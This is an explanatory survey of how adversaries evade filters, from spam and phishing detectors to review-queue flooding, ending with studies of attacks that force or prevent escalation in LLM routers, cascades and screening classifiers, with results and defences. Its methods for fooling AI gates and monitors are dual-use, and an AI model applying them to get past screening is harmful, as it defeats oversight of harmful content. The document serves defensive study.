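Early spam had predictable subject lines, such as offers to refinance a mortgage. When email programs began to filter on these lines, and later on telltale words in the message body, spammers put stray punctuation into the words or broke them up with invisible formatting code. A person could still read the text, but a filter looking for the whole word couldn't find it. Some filters then removed this clutter before checking the message and counted it as a further sign of spam. By 2003, spammers were also adding common English words and nonsense words, arranged so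 that recipients would hardly notice them. Spammers were therefore using good word attacks before Lowd and Meek measured them.

Spam also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with filters. Fawcett tracked selected words week by week in the spam that one recipient collected in 2002. He counted a word as bursting if it appeared more than four times in a week and the increase was statistically significant at the 1% level. Words from the "Nigerian money" scam burst in week 18, and "christmas" burst late in the year, while "free" and "click" kept coming back. Spammers presumably stop writing about Christmas in January because the season is over, so a word's disappearance from an archive doesn't prove that a filter caused it.

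In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) tracked spammers' tricks rather than their topics across three years of messages from a public archive. Some tricks died out, but others survived even though filters had rules to catch them. They identified the tricks using SpamAssassin's rules, so they could not count any that had no rule yet.

The share of spam in the mail also fluctuates, and the best cutoff moves with it. Fawcett cites a test in which spam made up between 32% and 90% of one person's daily mail within a single month. Suppose an operator minds a false positive ten times as much as a missed spam message. The operator should then block a message if

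L × p / (1 − p) > 10

where p is the share of spam and L is how many times more likely the message's words are in spam than in legitimate mail. At 32% spam, L has to exceed 21. At 90%, it only has to exceed 1.1. The best cutoff can therefore change a great deal within a month without any spammer trying to evade the filter.

### Signals that were expensive to change

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the software Facebook used to check every action on its site, about 25 billion a day in March 2011. The paper divides an attack into four phases. The attacker works unnoticed, Facebook detects the attack and prepares a response, the response works, and the attacker notices and changes the attack. Facebook tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the other two.

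In one case, phishers used stolen accounts to send the owners' friends messages with predictable subject lines. When Facebook filtered these, the phishers disguised the messages with punctuation, formatting code and images, as email spammers had, and varied the channels they used. Facebook then turned to users' spam reports, the senders' IP addresses and signs of the disguise. The IP addresses worked well because phishers could change them only with networks of hijacked computers or proxy servers.

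Facebook's earlier phishing classifiers relied heavily on IP addresses and the distance between successive logins, so attackers began logging in to stolen accounts through proxies and hijacked computers. IP addresses are no help against malware on the victim's own machine. Stein and colleagues found that user reports, combined with a simple message classifier, were the most effective signal against such malware. Attackers tried to game the reports too, so Facebook took each reporter's reputation into account and limited the rate of reports.

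Speed mattered more to Facebook than it does in most laboratory tests. In one phishing attack, the number of messages grew exponentially as the phishers took over more accounts, and Facebook did not detect it until the eighth hour. Stein and colleagues would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If those rates apply to the affected users, that means 20 false positives instead of 1,000.

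Attackers also split their activity to stay under limits. Facebook capped how much each account could do, so attackers ran many fake accounts in parallel. This resembles structuring, in which people split money into transactions small enough to avoid reporting requirements. Facebook could total some of the split activity because it kept running counts across accounts, such as how many times all users had posted a given link in the past hour.

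Facebook's rules could combine several scores. One example rule in the paper moves a message to the spam folder if it contains a link, scores above 0.41 on a fake-account classifier and scores above 0.74 on a bad-link classifier. Because both scores must be high, an attacker only has to lower one of them. If lowering one takes 3 units of effort and lowering the other takes 8, the attacker needs only 3. If the rule acted on either score, the attacker would have to lower both, which takes 11 units. But that rule would also catch more innocent messages. In practice, Facebook ran many rules at once, and a message had to get past every rule that applied to it.

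Facebook could also check for its own mistakes by switching off a rule's response for a small group of users. It could then see, for example, whether they rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labelled unwanted. The drawback is that some abuse reaches the test group.

### Hiding and delaying the response

Facebook let a suspected phishing account see its own messages while hiding them from everyone else. A phisher who checked only the sending account would think the attack was still working. A phisher with a second account among the recipients could find out that the messages were hidden, just as a spammer can check delivery with an account behind the same mail filter.

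Operators can also delay their response. Suppose a site lets each account message 350 strangers a day. An attacker tries 500, and the site blocks the account immediately. The same happens when the attacker tries 400 from another account, but 300 works. After three tries, the attacker knows the limit is between 300 and 400. If the site waited a day and then blocked a whole batch of accounts, each try would take a day, and the attacker couldn't be sure which behaviour had caused the block.

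But a delay also leaves the abuse in place for another day, which does a lot of damage when attacks grow exponentially. Hiding messages at once avoids this, but it deceives honest users whom the filter has misjudged. They can't appeal a decision they don't know about, so the operator doesn't get the complaints that would help reveal false positives.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes another way Facebook's later spam detector made feedback harder to use. The detector had four layers, and the upper ones aimed to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many test messages. Few events reached the bottom layer, where deep learning was most useful. The detector's response drew on several layers and came after a delay, so an attacker might not know which layer had caused it or whether machine learning had played any part.

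### Looking outside the review band

*Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes a Google screening system in which many models scored each advertisement and the page it led to. If confidence in the combined result was high, Google blocked or allowed the advertisement automatically. Advertisements with less certain results fell in a review band and might go to trained experts. Google considered wrongly blocking an advertisement and wrongly allowing one both too serious to accept more of one error in order to reduce the other.

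With frequent retraining, the same score could mean something different from one model version to the next, which made fixed cutoffs hard to use. Google therefore calibrated each version's scores so that the cutoffs could stay the same.

An operator who sends only uncertain items to human reviewers will never see a harmful item that the model confidently passes. According to *Beat the Machine*, many standard methods of choosing items for people to label have this flaw because they pick the cases where the model is least certain. Google instead sorted advertisements into bins by score and had experts check some from every bin. Uncertain ads were useful for training, high-scoring ads were likely to be violations that Google had not yet blocked, and low-scoring ads could reveal violations that the model had missed. The theory predicts that attackers with the most to gain will aim for scores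 low enough to avoid review, and checking low-scoring items is one of the few ways to find them.

Within each bin, Google favoured advertisements that many people saw:

priority = (number of times shown) / (random number between 0 and 1)

The experts reviewed the advertisements with the highest priority. In an invented example, they review every advertisement with a priority above 20,000, and one shown 10,000 times has a 50% chance of review. If the advertiser replaces it with 100 advertisements shown 100 times each, each has a 0.5% chance. On average, the experts review half an advertisement in either case. But catching the large one stops the whole campaign, while catching a small one stops only a hundredth of it unless Google can link the advertisements. Google's models used information about advertisers' accounts, which could help link them.

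Experts could also write rules by hand and deploy them within minutes of discovering a new kind of attack. These rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's impact, and Google removed them when they stopped working.

Sculley and colleagues think that involving people makes it harder for adversaries to reverse-engineer the system with test advertisements. This is plausible, since people take longer than a model to reach a verdict and are less consistent, but they did not test the idea. They also rescaled their published accuracy figures to protect sensitive data, so outsiders can see which methods worked better but not how many harmful advertisements got through.

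Some adversaries don't need to get near a cutoff, because they change the item after the filter has checked it. Google saved a snapshot of each advertisement when an expert labelled it, since the content could change later. *Towards Web Phishing Detection Limitations and Mitigation* (2022) examined 13,000 phishing pages from June 2020 and found attackers using this tactic. They hosted pages on reputable services and showed harmless content at first, then switched to the phishing content in the victim's browser, so the detector's score may have been right for the page it checked.

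### Phishing pages that left a detector unsure

Some phishing detectors check whether a page looks like a well-known brand's, as Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023). A page that looks like a bank's login page but has a different address is suspicious. Apruzzese and colleagues asked a security company for data from a deployed detector based on deep learning. In July 2022 alone, its results were "uncertain" for roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which scored close to the cutoff and went to experts for manual review.

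The vast majority of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The makers of these pages had used tricks that attackers had known for decades, such as blurring the brand's logo or adding a pattern to the background. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used gradients, in these pages or in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures.

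The sample in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Its 9,000 pages landed in the review band, so they had not yet passed. They would be false negatives, as the paper calls them, only if the experts had also let them through. The detector might have scored a skilled attacker's page as clearly legitimate, which would have kept it out of the sample.

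For *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues spent ten months collecting phishing emails that had passed every security layer at five companies before recipients reported them. To analyse these emails, they had to build a tool that could overcome cloaking, in which a site shows security scanners something different from what victims see. The sample leaves out every email that also fooled its recipient.

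A phishing page has to deceive a person as well as the detector. Yuan and colleagues showed 470 people screenshots of 15 pages each and asked which were legitimate. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw altered ones, including some of the 100 real evasive pages. Participants recognised the real evasive pages as phishing more easily than the ordinary ones. This fits Lowd and Meek's assumption that every change makes the attacker's message less effective.

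But the researchers also made altered pages, and three of their four alterations deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing pages: adding images at the bottom of the page, making the typed password visible and changing the background. Only added typos were clearly easier to notice. The participants knew the study was about phishing, so people would probably do worse at spotting it in everyday life.

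### Cheap tricks and expensive searches

The laboratory attacks on spam filters needed thousands of test messages. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject. Their results show that an expert can avoid much of the blind searching that a general algorithm has to do. They don't show that phishing detectors are weaker than spam filters, because the targets were different.

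The winning team submitted its solution last, and the third-placed team submitted first. Saving queries may therefore have taken extra time, and a real attacker has to pay for both queries and time. Suppose a query costs $1 and an hour of work costs $30. An attack with 320 queries and 40 hours would cost $1,520, while one with 608 queries and 10 hours would cost $908. Researchers seldom make such calculations. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

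Operators can reasonably start with the weaknesses that are easy to exploit, but a system that stops today's simple tricks isn't necessarily secure. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence also has to withstand attacks that nobody has developed yet. It examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and circumvented seven with attacks adapted to them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could search for a successful attack without gradients by making random changes, keeping whichever works best and repeating.

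Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove that real attackers never compute gradients, since a logo blurred with an algorithm's help may look just like one blurred by hand. Their evidence also dates from 2022, and sophisticated attacks can become easier over time. In the experiment by Jian and colleagues, a language model refined its disguises using a few hundred verdicts from a moderator, without guidance from a human expert.

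### Altered copies and coded spelling

Platforms also compare uploads with known harmful files and block those that are similar enough. On 15 March 2019, a gunman used Facebook to livestream his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook reported that it removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. Roughly one in five of the removed copies had got past the upload check. It also found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Screen recordings were especially hard to match, so Facebook began comparing the sound too.

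Only some of the 800 versions were attempts at evasion. According to Facebook, one group kept uploading versions edited to defeat its systems, but many other people changed the video without meaning to, for example by filming a screen with a phone. The total of 1.5 million leaves out any copies Facebook missed. Facebook had less trouble with chain letters. Stein and colleagues report that approximate text matching tended to work well on them, mainly because the people who forward them aren't trying to hide anything.

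Coded spelling has to stay recognisable to the people it is meant for. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014, during which Instagram restricted searches for tags that promoted eating disorders. Users switched to misspelled versions, which grew more elaborate over time. The communities that used them were more active and more supportive of disordered eating. The most committed users may have been the most willing to learn new spellings, so this doesn't show that the restrictions made anyone more extreme. A coded tag meant to reach strangers also has to be discoverable, which gives the platform a chance to find it.

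### When a platform stops looking

Besides requiring more confidence before a removal, Meta said in January 2025 that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and that it would wait for a user's report before acting on less serious ones. Someone who posts a lesser violation then has less reason to disguise it from a classifier and more reason to post it where nobody will report it. Meta can't measure this evasion by counting reports, since a drop could mean either less abuse or an audience less likely to report it.

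In January 2025, Meta also said that it had begun using language models to give a second opinion on some content before it took action, which should reduce false positives. Its report for the first quarter of 2025 added that language models were removing some posts from the queues for human review when they classified them with high confidence as breaking no rules. This saves reviewers' time but adds another cutoff, and posts that pass it get no human review.

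### Flooding the review queue

An adversary can also send more items than the reviewers can handle. In an invented example, reviewers can clear 12,000 items a day and receive 10,000 from ordinary traffic, of which 1,000 are harmful. An adversary adds 5,000 harmful items a day, which leaves 3,000 items unread at the end of each day. The reviewers choose items at random and make no mistakes. The site has to decide what to do with the unread items.

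The reviewers read 80% of the queue. On average, the 3,000 unread items include 1,000 from the adversary, 200 other harmful items and 1,800 harmless ones.

| Result per day | Overdue items pass | Overdue items stay blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's items published | 1,000 | 0 |
| Other harmful items published | 200 | 0 |
| Harmless items wrongly blocked | 0 | 1,800 |

If overdue items pass, an adversary can publish harmful content by flooding the review queue. If they stay blocked, the adversary publishes nothing but can still silence a fifth of the legitimate users whose posts go to review. Silencing them could be the aim, as in the poisoning attacks that make a spam filter block legitimate mail.

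Larger floods also work better per item. If the adversary adds A items, and A is more than 2,000, the share of the queue that goes unread is:

share unread = (A − 2,000) / (10,000 + A)

If the adversary adds 5,000 items, 20% of all items become overdue. If it adds 14,000, 50% do. In that second case, publishing overdue items lets through 7,000 of the adversary's items, while keeping them blocked also blocks 4,500 harmless ones.

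The order of review can make matters worse. Suppose the adversary cares about only 100 of the 5,000 items and uses the rest as decoys. If reviewers pick items at random, about 20 of the 100 go unread. If they start with the highest scores, and the 100 sit at the bottom of the review band, all 100 go unread. Whether they are published then depends on how the site handles overdue items.

A site could instead keep overdue items in the queue until somebody reads them. After ten days of the original attack, the backlog would be 30,000 items, or two and a half days' work. If the attack then stopped, the reviewers could clear only 2,000 of those items a day on top of their normal load, so they would need another 15 days to catch up. Hiring more people quickly may not be possible. Google tried inexpensive crowdsourced reviewers for its advertisements and found that their labels weren't good enough.

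The site could also publish overdue items from established accounts and hold back those from new ones. This would protect most ordinary users but make stolen accounts more valuable, and attackers on Facebook already valued these for their trusted status.

A language model that cleared 20% of the 15,000 items in the queue would remove the overflow of 3,000. But if it cleared the adversary's items at the same rate as everyone else's, it would publish 1,000 of them a day, as many as get through when overdue items pass unread.

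## Evidence from language model pipelines

Spammers and fraudsters usually try to keep their messages and transactions from reaching a more expensive reviewer. Users of a language model pipeline may instead want their queries to reach the more expensive reviewer, because it is a stronger model that gives better answers. Other people may benefit when a query stays with the weaker model and its mistake goes uncorrected. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested attacks with these two aims.

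### Where the scores act as gates

The simplest routers score each query and choose between a cheap, weak model and an expensive, strong one:

strong model if score ≥ cutoff, otherwise weak model

The operator sets the cutoff so that a chosen share of ordinary queries goes to the strong model. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) chose cutoffs that would send half of everyday chatbot queries to the strong model, but about 98% of exam questions and maths problems went there. A sudden rise in strong-model use can therefore come from honest users asking different kinds of questions.

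In a cascade, the score measures confidence in the weak model's answer. Some cascades calculate it from the weak model's output, such as the probability it gave its answer. Others use a decision module, a separate small model that reads the query and the answer. A screening classifier checks exchanges for harmful content and can pass doubtful ones to a stronger classifier or model.

| Gate | What produces the score | What the adversary controls | What the adversary can observe |
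|---|---|---|---|
| Router | A small model that reads the query | All or part of the query | The answer, and sometimes the model's name or the price |
| Cascade | The weak model's output, or a decision module | The query, and through it the weak model's answer | The answer, its delay and sometimes the price |
| Screening classifier | A cheap classifier that reads the exchange | The user's messages, and indirectly the replies | A refusal or an ordinary answer |

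Response time can reveal to a user which side of a cascade's cutoff a query fell on. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) found that response times in two-stage cascades form two groups, one for queries that stop at the first model and one for escalated queries. An operator could hide the difference by delaying the quick answers, but would lose the speed that makes a cascade attractive.

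### Confidence without a history

In the Italian bank experiments, the fraud detectors relied mostly on the customer's past payments, which the thief couldn't change. A router that reads only the current query has no such record to compare it with:

- payment score = f(this payment, earlier payments)
- router score = f(this query)
- cascade confidence = f(this query, the weak model's answer to it)

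The weak model's answer adds little independent evidence, because someone who changes the query can change both the answer and the confidence in it. An earlier attempt doesn't make the next one look more suspicious, whereas an earlier fraudulent payment can.

Attackers can also practise more easily against a language model pipeline than against a bank's fraud detector. Many routers and small language models are public, so an attacker can run a copy and read its scores, as a spammer can with SpamAssassin. A thief who wants to train a surrogate fraud detector first needs a bank's data. But if the attacker wants a good answer from the strong model, the altered query must still make sense to that model, just as spam must make sense to its recipient.

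*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends basing routes on information the application controls, such as the account tier and the task type declared in the application's code. Users can't change this information by rewording a query. But a router needs to judge how hard each question is, and this information reveals little about that, since customers on expensive plans also ask easy questions.

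### Forcing a router to escalate

A user might force escalation to get strong-model answers at a lower price. Suppose an application charges $0.01 per query because it expects to answer most queries with a cheap model, while the strong model costs $0.03 when bought directly. The user then saves $0.02 on each query they push to the strong model. An attacker who only wants to run up the operator's bill doesn't need a useful answer.

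Shafran and colleagues tested four public routers:

- The similarity router compares a query with earlier ones for which people had rated the two models' answers.
- The matrix factorization router predicts how well each model would answer.
- The BERT router is a small text classifier.
- The Llama router is a language model that rates a query's difficulty from 1 to 5.

In most tests, the strong model was Llama 3.1 8B and the weak one was a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B. The queries were 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K.

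The attacker added the same ten tokens to every query. In the first test, the attacker had full access to the router, and preparing the tokens took at most about half an hour on one GPU. The table shows how many of the queries normally sent to the weak model went to the strong one instead. The second figure in each cell is for ten random tokens.

| Router | MT-Bench: tailored / random | MMLU: tailored / random | GSM8K: tailored / random |
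|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 100% / 97% | 90% / 49% | 98% / 58% |
| Matrix factorization | 100% / 33% | 78% / 6% | 100% / 34% |
| BERT | 100% / 62% | 100% / 14% | 100% / 37% |
| Llama | 73% / 38% | 95% / 68% | 94% / 41% |

The tailored text succeeded 94% of the time on average, and no query moved from the strong model to the weak one. But random text also succeeded about 45% of the time, so part of the effect doesn't depend on knowledge of the router. These routers seem to treat strange text as difficult, which helps people who want their queries sent to the strong model. In 2017, unfamiliar text instead helped people avoid attention from Perspective, which gave most words it didn't recognise a fairly low toxicity score.

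Simply asking the router to treat a query as complex mostly failed when Shafran and colleagues tried it with four wordings. None moved any query up to the strong model on the matrix factorization router, and on maths problems all four sent the weak model every query that had been going to the strong one. However, one wording worked on at least 98% of queries against the BERT router. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns that users may write instructions to the router into their messages. That risk may be greater if the router is a general-purpose model that follows instructions, unlike the four routers Shafran and colleagues tested.

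The attack improved answers only when the strong model was clearly better than the weak one. Accuracy on maths problems rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, depending on the router, but MMLU results hardly changed because the two models were about equally good at those questions. With a version of GPT-4 as the strong model, maths accuracy rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. The strong model sometimes remarked on the jumbled text but usually still answered the question.

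**Transfer to other routers.** Shafran and colleagues also tested added text prepared for one router on another. On average, it moved 70% of weak-model queries to the strong model. On MMLU, the average was 57%, compared with 34% for random tokens, and rates for individual pairs of routers ranged from 16% to 82%. The four routers came from the same project and had learned from the same data, so the text could work less well on an unrelated router.

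The researchers tried the same 40 pieces of text, ten from each public router, on three commercial routing services, using the 72 MT-Bench questions. They had no inside access to these services.

| Service | Queries normally sent to the strong model | Other queries moved up | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79–91% | From $0.13 to $0.21–0.23 |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15–21% | Not reported |
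| OpenRouter | 4% | All with 9 of the 40 texts, none with the rest | From $0.03 to $0.25 when it worked |

Shafran and colleagues say the attack is also effective on NotDiamond, though less so than on Unify. But NotDiamond normally sent only about 13 of the 72 questions to the weak model, so 21% of those is fewer than three questions. The added text also moved 1–3% of the other questions from the strong model to the weak one. Overall, the share going to the strong model rose from 82% to at most about 85%.

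On OpenRouter, a user who tried the 40 texts in random order would need about four attempts on average to find one that worked, provided the service revealed which model had answered. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers needed thousands of tests. The number is much lower here because the attacker had already done most of the searching on public routers. The experiments date from around November 2024, and the services may have changed since.

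A later study, *RerouteGuard* (2026), also tested four routers on MT-Bench, MMLU and GSM8K. An attacker with partial knowledge succeeded close to 90% of the time against two of them. This result supports the finding that public routers are easy to mislead but adds no evidence about commercial services.

### Forcing a cascade to escalate

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, studied cascades that answer multiple-choice questions about images. One cascade paired a small and a large Gemma 4 model, and the other paired a small and a large Qwen3-VL model. The researchers tested three measures of the weak model's confidence:

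- Answer probability is the probability that the model gave to the letter it chose.
- Inverse perplexity is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response. If a response had three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the result would be the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71.
- Agreement is the average overlap in wording between five responses to the same question.

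The attacker put a patterned frame around each image and left the picture and the question unchanged. While preparing the frame, the attacker could see the weak model's token probabilities but didn't know which confidence measure or cutoff the cascade used. The table shows average confidence on 910 university-level questions from the MMMU collection.

| Confidence measure | Gemma: clean / framed | Qwen: clean / framed |
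|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.87 / 0.04 | 0.73 / 0.09 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.86 / 0.49 | 0.80 / 0.59 |
| Agreement | 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.48 / 0.24 |

The agreement score fell further than it may seem. Liu and colleagues include each response's overlap with itself in the average, so five responses that share no words still score 0.2. Qwen's score of 0.24 is close to that minimum.

The operator set the cutoff to escalate a chosen share of clean questions, and the frame pushed the actual share close to 100% at most settings. Blurring the image had almost no effect, and adding a request for the weak model to question its first choice had a moderate effect. The next table shows the accuracy of the whole cascade when the operator used answer probability and intended to escalate 10% of questions. MMBench and ScienceQA are two more collections of questions about images.

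| Weak model and questions | Clean | Framed, strong model from the same family | Framed, strong model from the other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MMBench | 74.4% | 89.7% | 88.0% |
| Gemma, MMMU | 40.2% | 55.1% | 59.1% |
| Gemma, ScienceQA | 74.8% | 87.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen, MMBench | 80.2% | 88.9% | 90.6% |
| Qwen, MMMU | 42.0% | 59.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen, ScienceQA | 88.4% | 94.9% | 87.6% |

The attacker got better answers in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception is the last figure in the table, which is slightly below the clean result. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that accuracy with the other family's strong model improved in every case. The MMBench figures are rough because that test had only 117 questions.

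A frame prepared on MMBench questions worked almost as well on the other two collections. But the tests with a strong model from the other family kept the original weak model, whose confidence the attacker had studied, so they don't show whether a frame prepared on one weak model would work on another.

The frame lowered confidence so far that the attacker didn't need to find the cutoff. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer stops just past the cutoff because each added word carries a penalty, but once this frame existed, going further took no extra effort. An operator who looked only for a cluster of queries near the cutoff would miss this attack, though an unusual number of queries with almost no confidence might reveal it.

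**The operator's bill.** A cascade's average cost per query is:

cost = cost of weak model + share escalated × cost of strong model

Suppose a weak-model answer costs 1 unit and a strong-model answer costs 20. If the cascade escalates 10% of queries, the average cost is 3 units. If attackers force it to escalate every query, the average rises to 21, more than the cost of using the strong model alone. If a tenth of queries come from attackers and all of those escalate, the average is 4.8, an increase of 60%. A single user who forces escalation does little harm, but a widely shared method could cancel much of the saving.

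### Preventing escalation

Preventing escalation is closer to what spammers do. If a company uses a cascade to check advertisements, a dishonest advertiser wants the weak model to classify an advertisement as acceptable and the cascade to accept that result. The advertiser may also have to mislead the decision module, which could otherwise rate the weak model's answer as doubtful and call the strong model.

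Sun and colleagues built an attack on both parts of the cascade. In their main tests, the attacker had full access to the weak model and the decision module and added eight tokens to the end of each input. The attack was designed to keep wrong answers from being escalated in one setting and to escalate every input in another. The table shows results for a cascade with GPT-2 as the weak model and Phi-3-medium as the strong one, on financial headlines, sentences from court rulings and news articles. Cost in the table combines token count with model size.

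| Task | Clean: accuracy, cost | Escalation prevented: accuracy, cost | Escalation forced: accuracy, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 78.0%, 13.4 | 23.0%, 7.3 | 63.0%, 22.5 |
| Court rulings | 71.0%, 14.1 | 21.0%, 4.8 | 67.5%, 19.5 |
| News topics | 78.0%, 17.4 | 19.5%, 5.8 | 70.5%, 24.2 |

Preventing escalation made the cascade much less accurate but cheaper, so an operator who watched only the bill might think the system was working well. Forcing escalation raised the cost by 38–67% on these tasks and reduced accuracy much less. Sun and colleagues could combine the two aims by varying the share of wrong answers they tried to escalate. When they set that share to 60%, accuracy on headlines was 50% and the cost was 18.3. The attack couldn't maximize both the cost and the loss of accuracy, because the strong model often corrects the weak one's mistakes.

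The study's largest effects are an 84.6% loss of accuracy and a 148.9% increase in cost, which come from different settings. Both are relative changes, so a fall in accuracy from 78% to 19.5% would be a 75% loss.

Another set of results separates damage to the models from damage to the decision module. In a cascade with the same models and a clean accuracy of 78%, the attack reduced the weak model's accuracy from 48% to 16%, the strong model's from 76% to 63%, and the whole cascade's to 21%. The decision module chose correctly, accepting right answers and escalating wrong ones, in only 18% of cases. The weak model was wrong in 84% of cases, so the module accepted a wrong answer in at least 66% of all cases, and most of the cascade's loss in accuracy came from these queries, which never reached the strong model.

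GPT-2 is very weak by current standards. A cascade that starts with a Qwen2.5 model fell from 85% to 52.5%, while its strong model fell from 91% to 84%. Better models reduced the damage but did not close the gap between the cascade and its strong model. Sun and colleagues also report that cascades were easier to push into unsafe answers than a strong model alone.

They give a general argument for why a cascade should be less accurate than its strong model, even without an attack. Whenever the cascade stops early, it uses the weak model's answer instead of the strong model's. The argument assumes that the strong model does at least as well on each group of queries that stops early, and better on at least one. That assumption failed for the clean GPT-2 cascade, which scored 78%, two points higher than its strong model alone, so the weak model must have been right on some queries that the strong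 one got wrong.

**Transfer to other cascades.** Sun and colleagues then used the added text, unchanged, on cascades they had built from commercial models. The decision modules were still small public models. The table shows the results for text prepared on the GPT-2 cascade to prevent escalation.

| Weak and strong model | Cascade accuracy | Strong model's accuracy alone | Cascade cost |
|---|---|---|---|
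| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% → 76.0% | 94.5% → 87.0% | $0.52 → $0.44 |
| Grok 3 mini, Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.0% → 74.5% | 94.0% → 88.0% | $0.38 → $0.21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% → 75.5% | 92.0% → 89.0% | $0.19 → $0.14 |

In Sun and colleagues' own figures, costs fell by 15–45%, as they should when an attack prevents escalation, although the paper describes this attack as raising costs while reducing accuracy. The decision modules tested were of the same general kind as the one the attacker had studied, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would work on a company's private decision module.

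Replacing only the decision module, originally BERT, could greatly change the attack's effect. With DistilBERT, the attack still reduced accuracy from 79.5% to 28.5%. With ALBERT, another BERT variant, accuracy fell only from 75% to 52%, and costs rose by 59%. ALBERT was harder to mislead, so it probably detected many of the weak model's new mistakes and escalated them. An attack meant to prevent escalation can therefore increase it if the attacker misjudges the decision module.

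In their tests of several routers, Shafran and colleagues found it easier to push queries up to the strong model than down to the weak one. With full access, they moved between 9% and 80% of strong-model queries down on three of the routers. They saw a similar reversal on the Llama router, where at most 5% of strong-model queries moved down and 21–55% of weak-model queries went up instead.

### Defences against both attacks

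A defence for a router or cascade has to use little compute, since a heavy check on every query would cancel the savings. Shafran and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely text looks to a language model. When queries were altered to attack the similarity router, one cutoff caught 97% of the altered maths problems and flagged 3% of ordinary ones. If 1% of all queries were altered, only about a quarter of flagged queries would be attacks. An operator could still accept this, because an honest user who is flagged might just get an answer from the weak model.

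When the attacker aimed for natural-looking text, the filter, at the same cutoff, caught none of the altered queries in the example the researchers examined. But evading the filter this way also weakened the attack in some cases. On MMLU, the share of queries moved up fell from 90% to 59% for the similarity router and from 100% to 66% for the BERT router.

Sun and colleagues tested four defences on the headlines cascade, where preventing escalation had reduced accuracy from 78% to 23%. Adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the added text raised accuracy to 29%. Filters that trimmed suspicious endings did better, reaching 42% with a perplexity filter, 41.5% with one that counts characters per token, and 50% with one that looks for unusual characters. Stricter settings caught more attacks but also interfered with more clean inputs:

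| Filter at its strictest setting | Attacks stopped | Clean inputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| Characters per token | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| Unusual characters | 25.5% | 6.5% |

Liu and colleagues tried compressing the images, adding noise and reducing the number of colours. Compression weakened the attack most but didn't restore normal behaviour. They didn't report a test of cropping, which would remove a frame of known width. An attacker who expected cropping could put the pattern elsewhere in the image, but it might then cover something the strong model needs.

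None of the three studies retrained the gate on altered queries, although retraining was the most effective remedy in Lowd and Meek's spam experiments. Retraining could bring back poisoning. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* notes that a router's past decisions can become training data for its later versions. An attacker who can submit many queries and see where they go might then influence future routes.

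**Limits for each user.** An operator could also look for accounts whose queries reach the strong model unusually often. Shafran and colleagues suggest adjusting the cutoff for each user so that the share of escalated queries stays steady. The router would then have some of the history that a fraud detector has, but it would penalise people who ask hard questions. The method also wouldn't work for new users until the operator had seen enough of their queries. An attacker could exploit this delay by opening many accounts, as attackers on Facebook did to get around its limits on activity.

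A limit would still leave users some control. Suppose the router lets each user send up to half of their queries to the strong model. A user who can force escalation can't exceed that half for long, but can choose which queries are in it. The limit then contains the operator's costs, but the router no longer decides which queries need the strong model.

**Certified error rates.** *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) proposes measuring the errors that each stage of a cascade adds and deploying the cascade only if every stage stays within its error limit. If no stage is confident enough to accept a query, the cascade returns one of the answers it has already produced, and the error limits don't cover these fallback answers. An attacker could therefore move a query outside the guarantee by making every stage uncertain. An attacker who prevents escalation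 creates inputs unlike those used to measure the errors.

### Screening in stages

A screening pipeline has a different weakness, because an exchange that passes the first stage may never reach the second. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the basic arithmetic for a design in which a second model checks only what the first one flags. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

- share of harmful items caught = first stage's share × second stage's share
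- false positive rate = first stage's rate × second stage's rate

In the paper's example, 5% of items are harmful. The first stage catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 30% of harmless items. The second stage catches 85% and wrongly flags 10%. For 10,000 items, the results are:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged | 450 | 383 |
| Harmless items flagged | 2,850 | 285 |
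| Harmful items missed | 50 | 117 |
| Share of flagged items that are harmful | 14% | 57% |

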